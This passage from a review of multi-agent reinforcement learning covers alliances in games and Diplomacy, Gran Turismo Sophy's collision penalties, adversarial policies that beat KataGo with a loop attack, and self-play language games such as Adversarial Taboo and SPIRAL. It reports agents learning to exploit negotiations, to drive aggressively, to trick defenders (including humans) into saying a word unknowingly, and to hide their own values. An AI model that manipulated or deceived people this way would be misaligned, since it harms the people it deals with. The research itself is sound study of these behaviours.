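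Zuckerman and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and left learning them to future work. Their results show that attacking a leader sometimes helps and sometimes backfires, but they don't show whether agents would learn to do it from wins and losses.

### Learning to form an alliance

Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether agents could learn to team up against a third player. They expected this to be hard because of what they call an alliance dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating against the third, but each is tempted to exploit the other or fears being exploited. They generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random and found such a dilemma in 54 per cent of them.

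In the three-player game Matching, each player chooses one of two actions, say heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two gets nothing, and the others get half each. If all three match, each gets one-third. Suppose one player always chooses heads. The other two would get half each if they both chose tails, but a player who switches to tails alone gets nothing. In simulations, both therefore learned to choose heads unless they started out allied.

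The pair did even worse in Odd One Out. Against a player who never changes its action, the other two could get three-eighths each by matching it three-quarters of the time. But if one of them sometimes matches, the other does better by never matching. Both tended to learn never to match, so the player who never changed won every game.

Hughes and colleagues then trained neural networks on a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour, and on each turn must give a chip to another player or throw one away. The player with the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share the win. Two players who exchange all their chips can leave the third with nothing, but the player who gives first may get nothing back.

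| Players | What they learned | Share of the win |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary learners | To throw chips away | One-third each |
| Two learners and a program that copies the first learner's actions | The first learner gives chips to the copier | Half each for the first learner and the copier |
| Two learners that can make binding contracts and one that cannot | The two with contracts exchange chips | Half each for the two with contracts |

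Ordinary reinforcement learning could exploit a partner that reliably returned favours, but it didn't create such a partner. Contracts solved this problem. On each turn, a player could name a partner and propose an action for itself and one for the partner. If two players made the same proposal, the game forced them to carry it out. When all three learners could make contracts, they competed to be in the pair that shared the win.

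In another version, agents could break their promises, but lost a point if they had not kept them within six turns. Early in training, agents acted almost at random and broke most contracts, so they would have learned never to sign any. Hughes and colleagues therefore made them propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time. The agents first learned to sign agreements to throw chips away, and later found the more profitable agreements to exchange them.

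When two agents formed an alliance, each raised its share from one-third to one-half. Because the game was constant-sum, their gain came from the third agent, which got nothing, although nobody had rewarded the others for harming it. An arbitrary difference, such as which agent lacked access to contracts, could determine which one lost out.

### Diplomacy after self-play

Diplomacy is a board game in which alliances form and break up in almost every match. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack or defence, even if that unit belongs to a different power. When one player gets far ahead, human players often work together to stop that player and force a draw.

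In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet to play a version of Diplomacy without messages. Players in this version can communicate only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's attack to suggest an alliance. DipNet first learned to imitate human players from more than 150,000 games. It then played all seven powers against one another.

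The self-play reward was the average of two parts. In the first, an agent got 1 point for gaining a supply centre and lost 1 for losing one. In the second, awarded at the end of the game, a sole winner got 34 points, while players in a draw divided 34 points in proportion to their centres. Suppose three powers have 17, 10 and 7 centres. If they agree to a draw, they get 17, 10 and 7 points, but if the leader takes one more centre, it gets all 34 and the others get none. The weaker powers therefore have a strong reason to combine against a leader who is about to win. Until then, an agent earns the same point for taking a centre from the leader as for taking one from any other power.

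Paquette and colleagues measured cooperation by counting how many support orders went to another power. They also counted how many of those orders were necessary for the attack or defence to succeed.

| Players | Supports given to another power | Share of these that made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| DipNet after imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

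DipNet already supported other powers less often than humans did after imitation alone, so self-play did not cause the gap. Self-play raised the share of supports that went to other powers from 7.4 to 9.1 per cent, but made that support less useful. Multiplying the two columns shows that useful support for another power fell from about 0.75 per cent of all supports after imitation to 0.48 per cent after self-play.

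Frequent support for other powers is also weak evidence of an alliance. A version of DipNet that couldn't see the board gave 12.1 per cent of its supports to other powers, but fewer than 1 in 100 of these made a difference. Paquette and colleagues didn't report which powers the supported attacks targeted, so we can't tell from their figures whether DipNet singled out leaders.

Self-play did not significantly change DipNet's overall strength. Its TrueSkill rating was 28.1 after imitation and 27.4 after self-play. A single self-play agent won 14.0 per cent of games against six copies of the imitation agent, while a single imitation agent won 6.2 per cent against six self-play agents. The six self-play agents may have worked together against the outsider or may have played better individually.

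Later Diplomacy agents kept self-play close to human play, much as DeepMind had penalized AlphaStar for departing too far from human choices. This has an extra advantage in a free-for-all, because people may not understand signals that an agent invents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two agents that Meta introduced in 2022, Diplodocus for the game without messages and Cicero for the full game. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, noticed unexpected strategies in both. In one game Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early, which players would often see as an act of war.

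Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language, learned to exploit features of the negotiations. According to the account, a player has to do this sparingly, because each time makes the other player less likely to trust them later. A Diplomacy player who may need help again therefore has a selfish reason to limit betrayal. These are anecdotes about single games, so they don't show how often either agent formed or broke alliances.

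### Language models and So Long Sucker

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. They found that larger models did best. Any alliances the models formed came from their general training, not from self-play on Diplomacy.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy. They broke each turn into a decision for one unit at a time and trained the model towards an equilibrium strategy. The model outperformed Cicero with 1.5 per cent as much training data. But a stronger player may have better tactics, better alliances or both, so this result alone doesn't show that training taught the model to cooperate.

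Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed So Long Sucker for four players. It seems an ideal test of betrayal because a player usually needs allies to survive but only one can win. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents on it through self-play, with one network learning from all four players. They removed the negotiations to make the game easier to learn.

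Sharan and Adak's agents averaged rewards of 102 to 108 per game, about half the maximum, while random play averaged -9. An agent earned up to 5 points for each legal move, with less for moves late in the game, and lost 5 points for each illegal one. It could therefore score well by following the rules and finishing quickly. They compared their agents only with random play and didn't count alliances or betrayals, so the experiment provides little evidence about either.

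There is more evidence that self-play fails to teach alliances than that it teaches agents to gang up. Ordinary learners missed profitable alliances in Hughes and colleagues' games, and self-play made DipNet's help to other powers less useful. The learners that did gang up had either a partner programmed to return favours or contracts that the game enforced. This isn't very reassuring about more capable agents, because they might learn to reciprocate or already know how from human data.

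Attacking the leader is easier to learn than forming an alliance, because a player can do it alone. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Paquette and colleagues measured how often their agents attacked the leader. MP-Mix is a reason to expect such attacks in some games, but its programmers wrote the rule for attacking the leader, so the program did not learn it.

### Racing without ramming

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for a car-racing game, shows how rewards for getting ahead can encourage harm that developers then have to discourage. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, first rewarded the agent for its progress around the track. It learned to drive faster than the best humans when alone on the track. But behind a fast opponent, it could earn plenty of reward by following instead of risking an overtake.

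They therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars:

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i').$$

Here $d_i$ is opponent $i$'s distance ahead of the agent in metres, negative if the opponent is behind, and $d_i'$ is the same distance a moment later. The sum covers opponents up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. Losing ground is penalised as much as gaining it is rewarded, so the agent can't gain reward by letting a car past and overtaking it again.

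This reward doesn't distinguish between driving faster and slowing an opponent down. Suppose three cars are nearby. If the agent gains 10 metres on all of them by driving faster, it earns 30 points for passing, plus its reward for progress. If it bumps one of them and sets it back 10 metres, it earns 10 points. The passing reward ends once the other car is more than 20 metres behind, so the agent gains nothing by setting it back further.

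Penalties for collisions had to outweigh this incentive. Human judges decide who is to blame for a collision in a race, and their rules are ambiguous. Wurman and colleagues first tried penalties that reflected blame, but judges and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. They then penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. Hitting a car from behind brought an extra penalty, which grew with the square of the difference in speed.

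On Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, this wasn't enough, but a larger penalty for every collision made the agent timid. Wurman and colleagues instead added a separate penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as hitting the side of another car on a straight. In tests, removing parts of the collision penalties made the agent notably more aggressive, and removing the passing reward made it less competitive.

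The choice of opponents also affected how the agent drove. An agent that trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. An agent trained by plain self-play, racing only its own copies, would run into humans because they sometimes brake slightly earlier than Sophy would. Wurman and colleagues used a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers as opponents.

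They also selected the final agent on more than results. They narrowed thousands of saved versions to those with the best combinations of lap times, collisions and time off the track. A committee reviewed further tests and videos, ran a tournament among the remaining candidates, and considered test drivers' opinions. An agent that won by ramming would have had to pass several checks for that behavior.

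In July 2021, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. After more work on the training and rewards, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the race at Sarthe, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

Sophy's aggression is evidence that a reward for relative position can produce harmful driving, but it could equally have been careless overtaking or deliberate attempts to hit other cars. Wurman and colleagues did not test whether an agent would go out of its way to hit a car when it gained nothing by doing so. They found that the aggression varied a good deal with the penalties and the opponents, so it wasn't a fixed result of training to get ahead.

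Later racing agents faced the same trade-off. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an agent that raced using camera images. Its developers chose a saved version that spent less time in collisions than the worst human they had observed, but more than the human champion.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions from a text description. Another model compared the trained agents in pairs, using race data and video, and the system kept the agent that did best. With some human feedback after each round, this produced agents competitive with Sophy. The agents still competed to be selected, but selection depended on a model's judgment, and winning the race was only one factor in it.

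## Beating the champions: opponents trained against one fixed agent, 2020 to 2026

Sony's researchers trained Gran Turismo Sophy against a mixture of opponents, because agents trained against only one kind drove badly against others. Other researchers deliberately train an agent against a single opponent. They freeze a strong agent, called the victim, and reward a second agent, the adversary, only for beating it. AlphaStar's main exploiters had a similar task, but their targets kept learning.

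Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In state $s$ the adversary chooses an action $a$, and the victim's fixed policy $\pi_v$ supplies the victim's action $a_v$. If $T$ gives the next state in the original game, the adversary's environment is

$$T_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = T(s,a,a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

The method also gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much an opponent playing the best response can gain against it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1, and the players take each side equally often, an unexploitable agent averages at least 0 against any opponent. If an adversary wins 97 per cent of games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94. It could be higher, because training may not find the best response. For the same reason, an adversary's failure doesn't show that the victim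 is safe.

### Simulated football and wrestling

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019, published at a conference in 2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries to beat agents that control simulated robots. These victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many. It was rewarded for winning and penalised for losing or drawing. It could play the victim an unlimited number of times but had no access to the victim's parameters.

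In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either.

Lying down doesn't work in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries also did poorly when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this body gave the adversary fewer joint positions to confuse the victim with, though a four-legged robot may simply be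 harder to topple.

To find out why the runner fell, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner's network and gave it a fixed, typical starting position instead.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner made the runner play worse, but hiding the adversary restored its play almost completely. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games.

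Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10 per cent. But the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games. New adversaries trained against these runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping them.

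Both kinds of adversary trained on the same reward, but only the second interfered physically with its victim. Adversaries began tripping the runner once confusing it had stopped working. One would expect this from a reward for winning alone, without any separate preference for harm.

### Two attacks on KataGo

These robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Like KataGo, their adversary combined a neural network with tree search, but it learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random parameters and played successively stronger versions of KataGo.

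The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. Under the rules KataGo was using, those stones stopped the area from counting, but KataGo passed anyway. It estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, but won only about 1 per cent of such games. The adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. After a simple patch stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost every game.

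Tony Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary also beat the original program, even when KataGo searched deeply.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

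More search helps KataGo, but too slowly to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given 1 billion.

### Stones in a loop

The second adversary's attack depends on how Go players capture stones. A player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack has three stages:

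1. The adversary places a small group that seems doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a loop of stones that connects back to itself.
2. The adversary slowly surrounds the loop from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. The adversary closes the last way out and captures the whole loop, which decides the game.

In one typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. KataGo could have saved its loop of stones with an easy move at any time until move 189. In most of the games it lost, its estimate stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before it.

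Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that such networks learn to judge whether a group is safe using a method that fails when the group forms a loop. These loops are very rare in normal play, so self-play would have given KataGo few chances to correct the mistake.

### Losing to beginners

The adversary that beat KataGo plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary played over 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

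No single rating per player can describe these results. Suppose a novice beats the adversary in 75 per cent of games, and the adversary beats KataGo in 97 per cent. Elo ratings fitted to those two results would predict that the novice beats KataGo about 99 per cent of the time, when in fact the novice would have practically no chance.

KataGo's record against professionals and other programs measured its strength only against those opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed a spinning-top model of games, in which cycles become rare near the highest skill levels. A cycle that includes both a novice and KataGo suggests that KataGo is further from the top than its record implied. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, or beating strong opponents, from perfect play, or choosing an optimal move in every legal position. It tests AlphaZero-style agents for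 perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, where an exact solver can check each move. Full-board Go has no such solver, so developers can't measure absolute skill this way.

The adversary could beat the KataGo network it was trained against and that network's close relatives, but could do little else. Attacks that beat the latest network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a much earlier and weaker one. After studying the games, Tony Wang and colleagues suggest that the early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and that some of these happened to save its stones.

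### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won only about 6 per cent of games, even when KataGo didn't search. After further training, a new version of the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network searching with 4,096 visits.

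Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In the first, a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds, and the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The second replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each row of the table shows an adversary trained against that row's program.

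| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Copy of KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used loops. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December network fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developers then added positions from that attack to its training, but another adversary still won more than half its games against the May network.

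The vision transformer lost despite being a strong player. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. Since it failed too, KataGo's type of network cannot be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. They did not test this by training an equally strong program without self-play.

After nine rounds, the defender could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits the new adversary won only 4 per cent, so the defence did make attacks harder, though it worked best against attacks the defender had practised against. To a human, the new loops differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to stop.

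Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without loops. The December 2023 network needlessly gave away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary using this attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks, or using methods such as PSRO that train against a varied pool of opponents.

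### Networks since then

A different network design may reduce the weakness without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes networks that combine the type of layer KataGo uses with transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that such a network handled a set of loop positions better but remained vulnerable.

In April 2026 KataGo's training site announced a new, very strong large network. It may still mishandle loops, since earlier networks kept that weakness while growing stronger for years. Only a new attack on this network could show whether it does.

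Training against pools of opponents has not solved the problem in other games either. *Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments with league training and PSRO in which people could still beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

### How much access an attacker needs

One objection is that these attacks are unrealistic because the attacker has privileged access to the victim. The Go adversaries could play KataGo as often as they liked and use its network to evaluate any position, both in training and during games. An ordinary opponent can do neither. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender won only 13 per cent without its search, which relied on the defender's network.

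But attackers need much less access to exploit a weakness than to find it. The adversary trained against KataGo also beat two other superhuman programs it had never practised against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat such programs.

People transferred the attack to other programs far better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a program unconnected to the team, the strongest then on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

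A developer can make the initial search for an attack harder by keeping a program private, limiting how many games strangers may play against it, or updating it often. Privacy alone did not protect FineArt, a closed program from Tencent. Players beat it with an attack that researchers had found by training against KataGo.

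## Zero-sum language games for training language models, 2024 to 2026

A Go program's only task is to win at Go, so a weakness like KataGo's is a failure at that task. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models on games where winning matters little in itself, hoping that the skills learned will carry over to mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

Developers often train language models to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which people have to collect and check for each new subject. Self-play avoids this work because the rules of the game determine the winner. It also gives the model an opponent that improves as the model does.

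### Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for a language game whose result a program could check. They ruled out negotiation because they thought human judges or another model would have to decide the outcome. They also distrusted having a model grade its own answers, since this can reinforce its existing errors.

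Adversarial Taboo is a conversation game between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows the secret word. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but can't say it, and wins if the defender says it without realizing it is the secret word. The defender can end the game at any time by announcing a guess, and wins if the guess is right or loses if it is wrong. If neither player wins within a set number of turns, the game is a draw.

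If the word is "umbrella", the attacker might ask what people should carry in the rain. A defender that answers "an umbrella" loses, but it wins if it instead announces "umbrella" as its guess at the target word. The attacker therefore needs a question that leads the defender to say the word without revealing that it is the target.

The method, known as SPAG, trains one model for both roles:

1. GPT-4 plays the game against itself. The model learns to imitate the attacker in games the attacker won and the defender in games the defender won.
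2. A frozen copy of the model plays both roles, with secret words from a list of 50,000 common ones.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the model on these saved games. If the attacker's total reward is $R$, the defender's is $-R$.
4. The updated model plays a new set of games, and the process repeats for three rounds in all.

Training on saved games takes less computation than generating new conversations for every update, but the games become outdated as the model changes. Cheng and colleagues correct for this by weighting each reply by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. A reply whose probability has risen from 2 to 3 per cent gets a weight of 1.5.

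Cheng and colleagues tried the method on two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Both improved on a broad range of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Imitating GPT-4 may explain part of the improvement but can't explain all of it, because scores kept rising over the three rounds of self-play.

Adversarial Taboo also rewards getting someone to do something without noticing. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019), an early paper on the game, reports that an attacking program often beat human defenders, even when they knew the rules and that they were playing. The program followed a set strategy and was not trained by self-play, but its success shows that the skill can work on people.

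### SPIRAL's three games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games, using newly played matches for every update. The three games came from a library of more than 50 text games that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *TextArena*.

- Tic-tac-toe is the usual game on a grid of three by three squares.
- Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and bets without seeing the other's.
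- In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources such as wheat and wood, which are worth different amounts to each of them.

On each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then its move. It receives a reward only at the end of the game, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. The same network plays both sides, with a prompt that specifies its role.

The two roles may not have equal chances, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, for example. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$. After a game with result $R_p$, it updates the baseline and subtracts it from the result:

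$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

The policy gradient then uses the remainder $A_{G,p}$ instead of the result. By the end of training, the player who moved first won 62.4 per cent of self-play games. For a single type of game with that win rate and no draws, the baselines would settle near 0.25 for the first player and -0.25 for the second, so a win would count as 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second.

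One baseline for both roles wouldn't help, because the average result over both roles is always zero in self-play.

Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until some answers contained only a move such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which first changed the network erratically and then hardly at all. The reward also did not directly encourage reasoning, because a win counted the same with or without it.

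### Self-play against fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. The table shows the average benchmark score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, after training on Kuhn poker. The average covers eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

| Training opponent | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0% |
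| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4% |
| Itself | 43.4% |

The model that trained against Gemini raised its win rate from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its benchmark score ended slightly below where it started. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had found weaknesses in Gemini instead of learning to reason better, much as AlphaStar's exploiters learned narrow attacks on particular opponents. The early games may also have taught it little, because it lost all of them.

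The self-play model won 51 to 52 per cent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, but this narrow margin is a poor measure of its progress. After training on all three games, the model's average win rate in them against Gemini-2.0-Flash was 47 per cent, up from 18 per cent.

### Scores outside the games

SPIRAL improved benchmark scores for every model in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues compared SPIRAL with training a model to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself.

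| Model | Before | After imitation | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Base is unlikely to be due to chance, since three runs averaged 44.5 per cent and varied by only about half a point. Imitating twice as many games didn't help. Training on a single game gave 41.3 per cent with tic-tac-toe, 43.4 with Kuhn poker and 40.0 with negotiation.

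The three base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or solve problems step by step, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. Models trained to do these things gained much less. The last two models in the table gained 2.0 and 1.4 points, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 1.8.

To find out which habits of reasoning carried over from poker to mathematics, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for them in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, the poker-playing model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics attempts. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the mathematics attempts, where they are less often useful.

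Working through cases is common in mathematics, and the model may have learned it from text it was trained on before the games, so similar percentages don't show that the games taught the habit. Better evidence would be that the habit became more common in mathematics after game training but not after other training.

### How a trade gets a winner

Tic-tac-toe and poker are zero-sum, but trade normally isn't. In Simple Negotiation, both players can gain by swapping something they value less for something they value more. *MEMO* (2026) describes the aim of the game as maximizing the value of one's own resources, as do Liu and colleagues. Yet SPIRAL turns every result into a win, a loss or a draw, which requires comparing the players.

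Liu and colleagues don't explain how the game makes this comparison. Li and colleagues built four new games on Simple Negotiation for GameSmith, and they specify that the player whose resources grow more in value wins those games.

Suppose player 1 values wheat at 5 points and wood at 9, while player 2 values wheat at 12 and wood at 7. If player 1 gives two wheat for two wood, it gains $18 - 10 = 8$ points and player 2 gains $24 - 14 = 10$. The table compares this large trade with three other outcomes.

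| Outcome | Player 1 gains | Player 2 gains | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trade | 8 | 10 | 18 | Player 2 |
| Small trade | 3 | 1 | 4 | Player 1 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | Draw |
| Harmful trade | -1 | -4 | -5 | Player 1 |

The large trade is player 1's best outcome if the goal is to score as many points as possible, but its worst if the goal is to win. When the goal is to win, the harmful trade is also as good as the small one. The rule thus gives player 1 a reason to accept a loss of points when player 2 loses more, since that loss doesn't reduce player 1's reward.

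If both players knew each other's values and wanted only to win, they would have no reason to trade, because any trade that put one player ahead would put the other behind, and the other should refuse it. They trade only because each is unsure how much the other gains. The rule therefore rewards players for working out how much the other player values each resource and hiding how much they value it themselves.

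*PieArena* (2026) distinguishes creating value, which means increasing the total gain from a deal, from claiming value, which means increasing one's own share of it. Under GameSmith's rule, a player wins a beneficial trade by getting more than half of the gain, however small the gain is. Player 1 therefore wins the small trade, with 75 per cent of the gain, but not the large one, with 44 per cent.

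Other bargaining tasks give models a reason to reach an agreement. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) describe an environment that tests whether models can claim a good share for themselves and also cooperate enough to make a deal. They use it to test leading models and to train open ones by reinforcement learning.

SPIRAL's models didn't become especially good negotiators. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model trained on all three games won 33 per cent of negotiations, and one trained only on negotiation won 39 per cent. An instruction-tuned model with no game training won 46 per cent.

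### GameSmith

Three hand-written games are a narrow basis for training. MARSHAL, another 2026 project, extended multi-turn self-play to several games. Li and colleagues report that its developers also identified the supply of new games as the main limit. GameSmith therefore uses language models to write new games.

It starts with three templates based on SPIRAL's games: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources. One language model writes the rules of a new game, and another writes the code for them. The template's code assigns the rewards, so the new code can't stop the game from being zero-sum.

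Automated tests then check, for example, that games end and that players can't see hidden information. Another model writes its own version of each game from the same rules, and GameSmith rejects the game if the two versions produce different results. In Clampdown, one of the games that passed, a player captures an opponent's piece by trapping it between two of its own.

Li and colleagues tested these checks by planting 30 errors in SPIRAL's games. The checks caught all of them, but only the comparison between two versions caught errors that recorded the loser as the winner, which would have trained a model to lose. The other checks missed these errors because rewards still added up to zero and every game still ended normally.

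The language models proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection. These 26 games and SPIRAL's three, with changes to rules, board sizes and notation, gave 336 variants.

With so many variants, training rarely plays the same one often enough for SPIRAL's running averages to stay accurate. GameSmith instead combines two estimates of the expected result:

$$b = \frac{K\bar y + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}.$$

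Here $\bar y$ is the model's average result over its $K$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The prediction $m$ is based on the results of earlier games with similar rules, sizes and seats, and $\kappa$, usually 4, sets its weight. If four other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win counts as 0.7.

GameSmith also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is, so a win from an almost won position earns less credit. In trading games, this estimate uses the player's own gain so far but not the opponent's, because a player can't see the opponent's values. The estimate is only a baseline, so the player is still rewarded for winning and not for its own gain.

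Before self-play, each model imitated games that Qwen3-32B played against itself. Li and colleagues tested the models on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
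| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17.0 from imitation and 2.4 from self-play. Self-play added even less to the Mistral and GLM models. When Li and colleagues used SPIRAL's baselines on the same games, self-play added 1.7 points to the larger Qwen model and 0.2 to the smaller one, while the other two models' scores fell slightly.

Variety helped more than quantity. With the amount of training data held constant, imitation training on 23 families of games gave Qwen3-4B-Base an average of 63.5 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent for four families. With all 29 families, about 1,000 games gave nearly the full benefit.

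### Is the contest responsible?

A model might improve because it learned to outthink an opponent, because it practised reasoning of any kind, or just because it learned to give answers in the required format. In SPIRAL, format seems to have mattered at first. Before training, games lasted an average of 1.7 moves, but winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many games probably ended with an invalid move.

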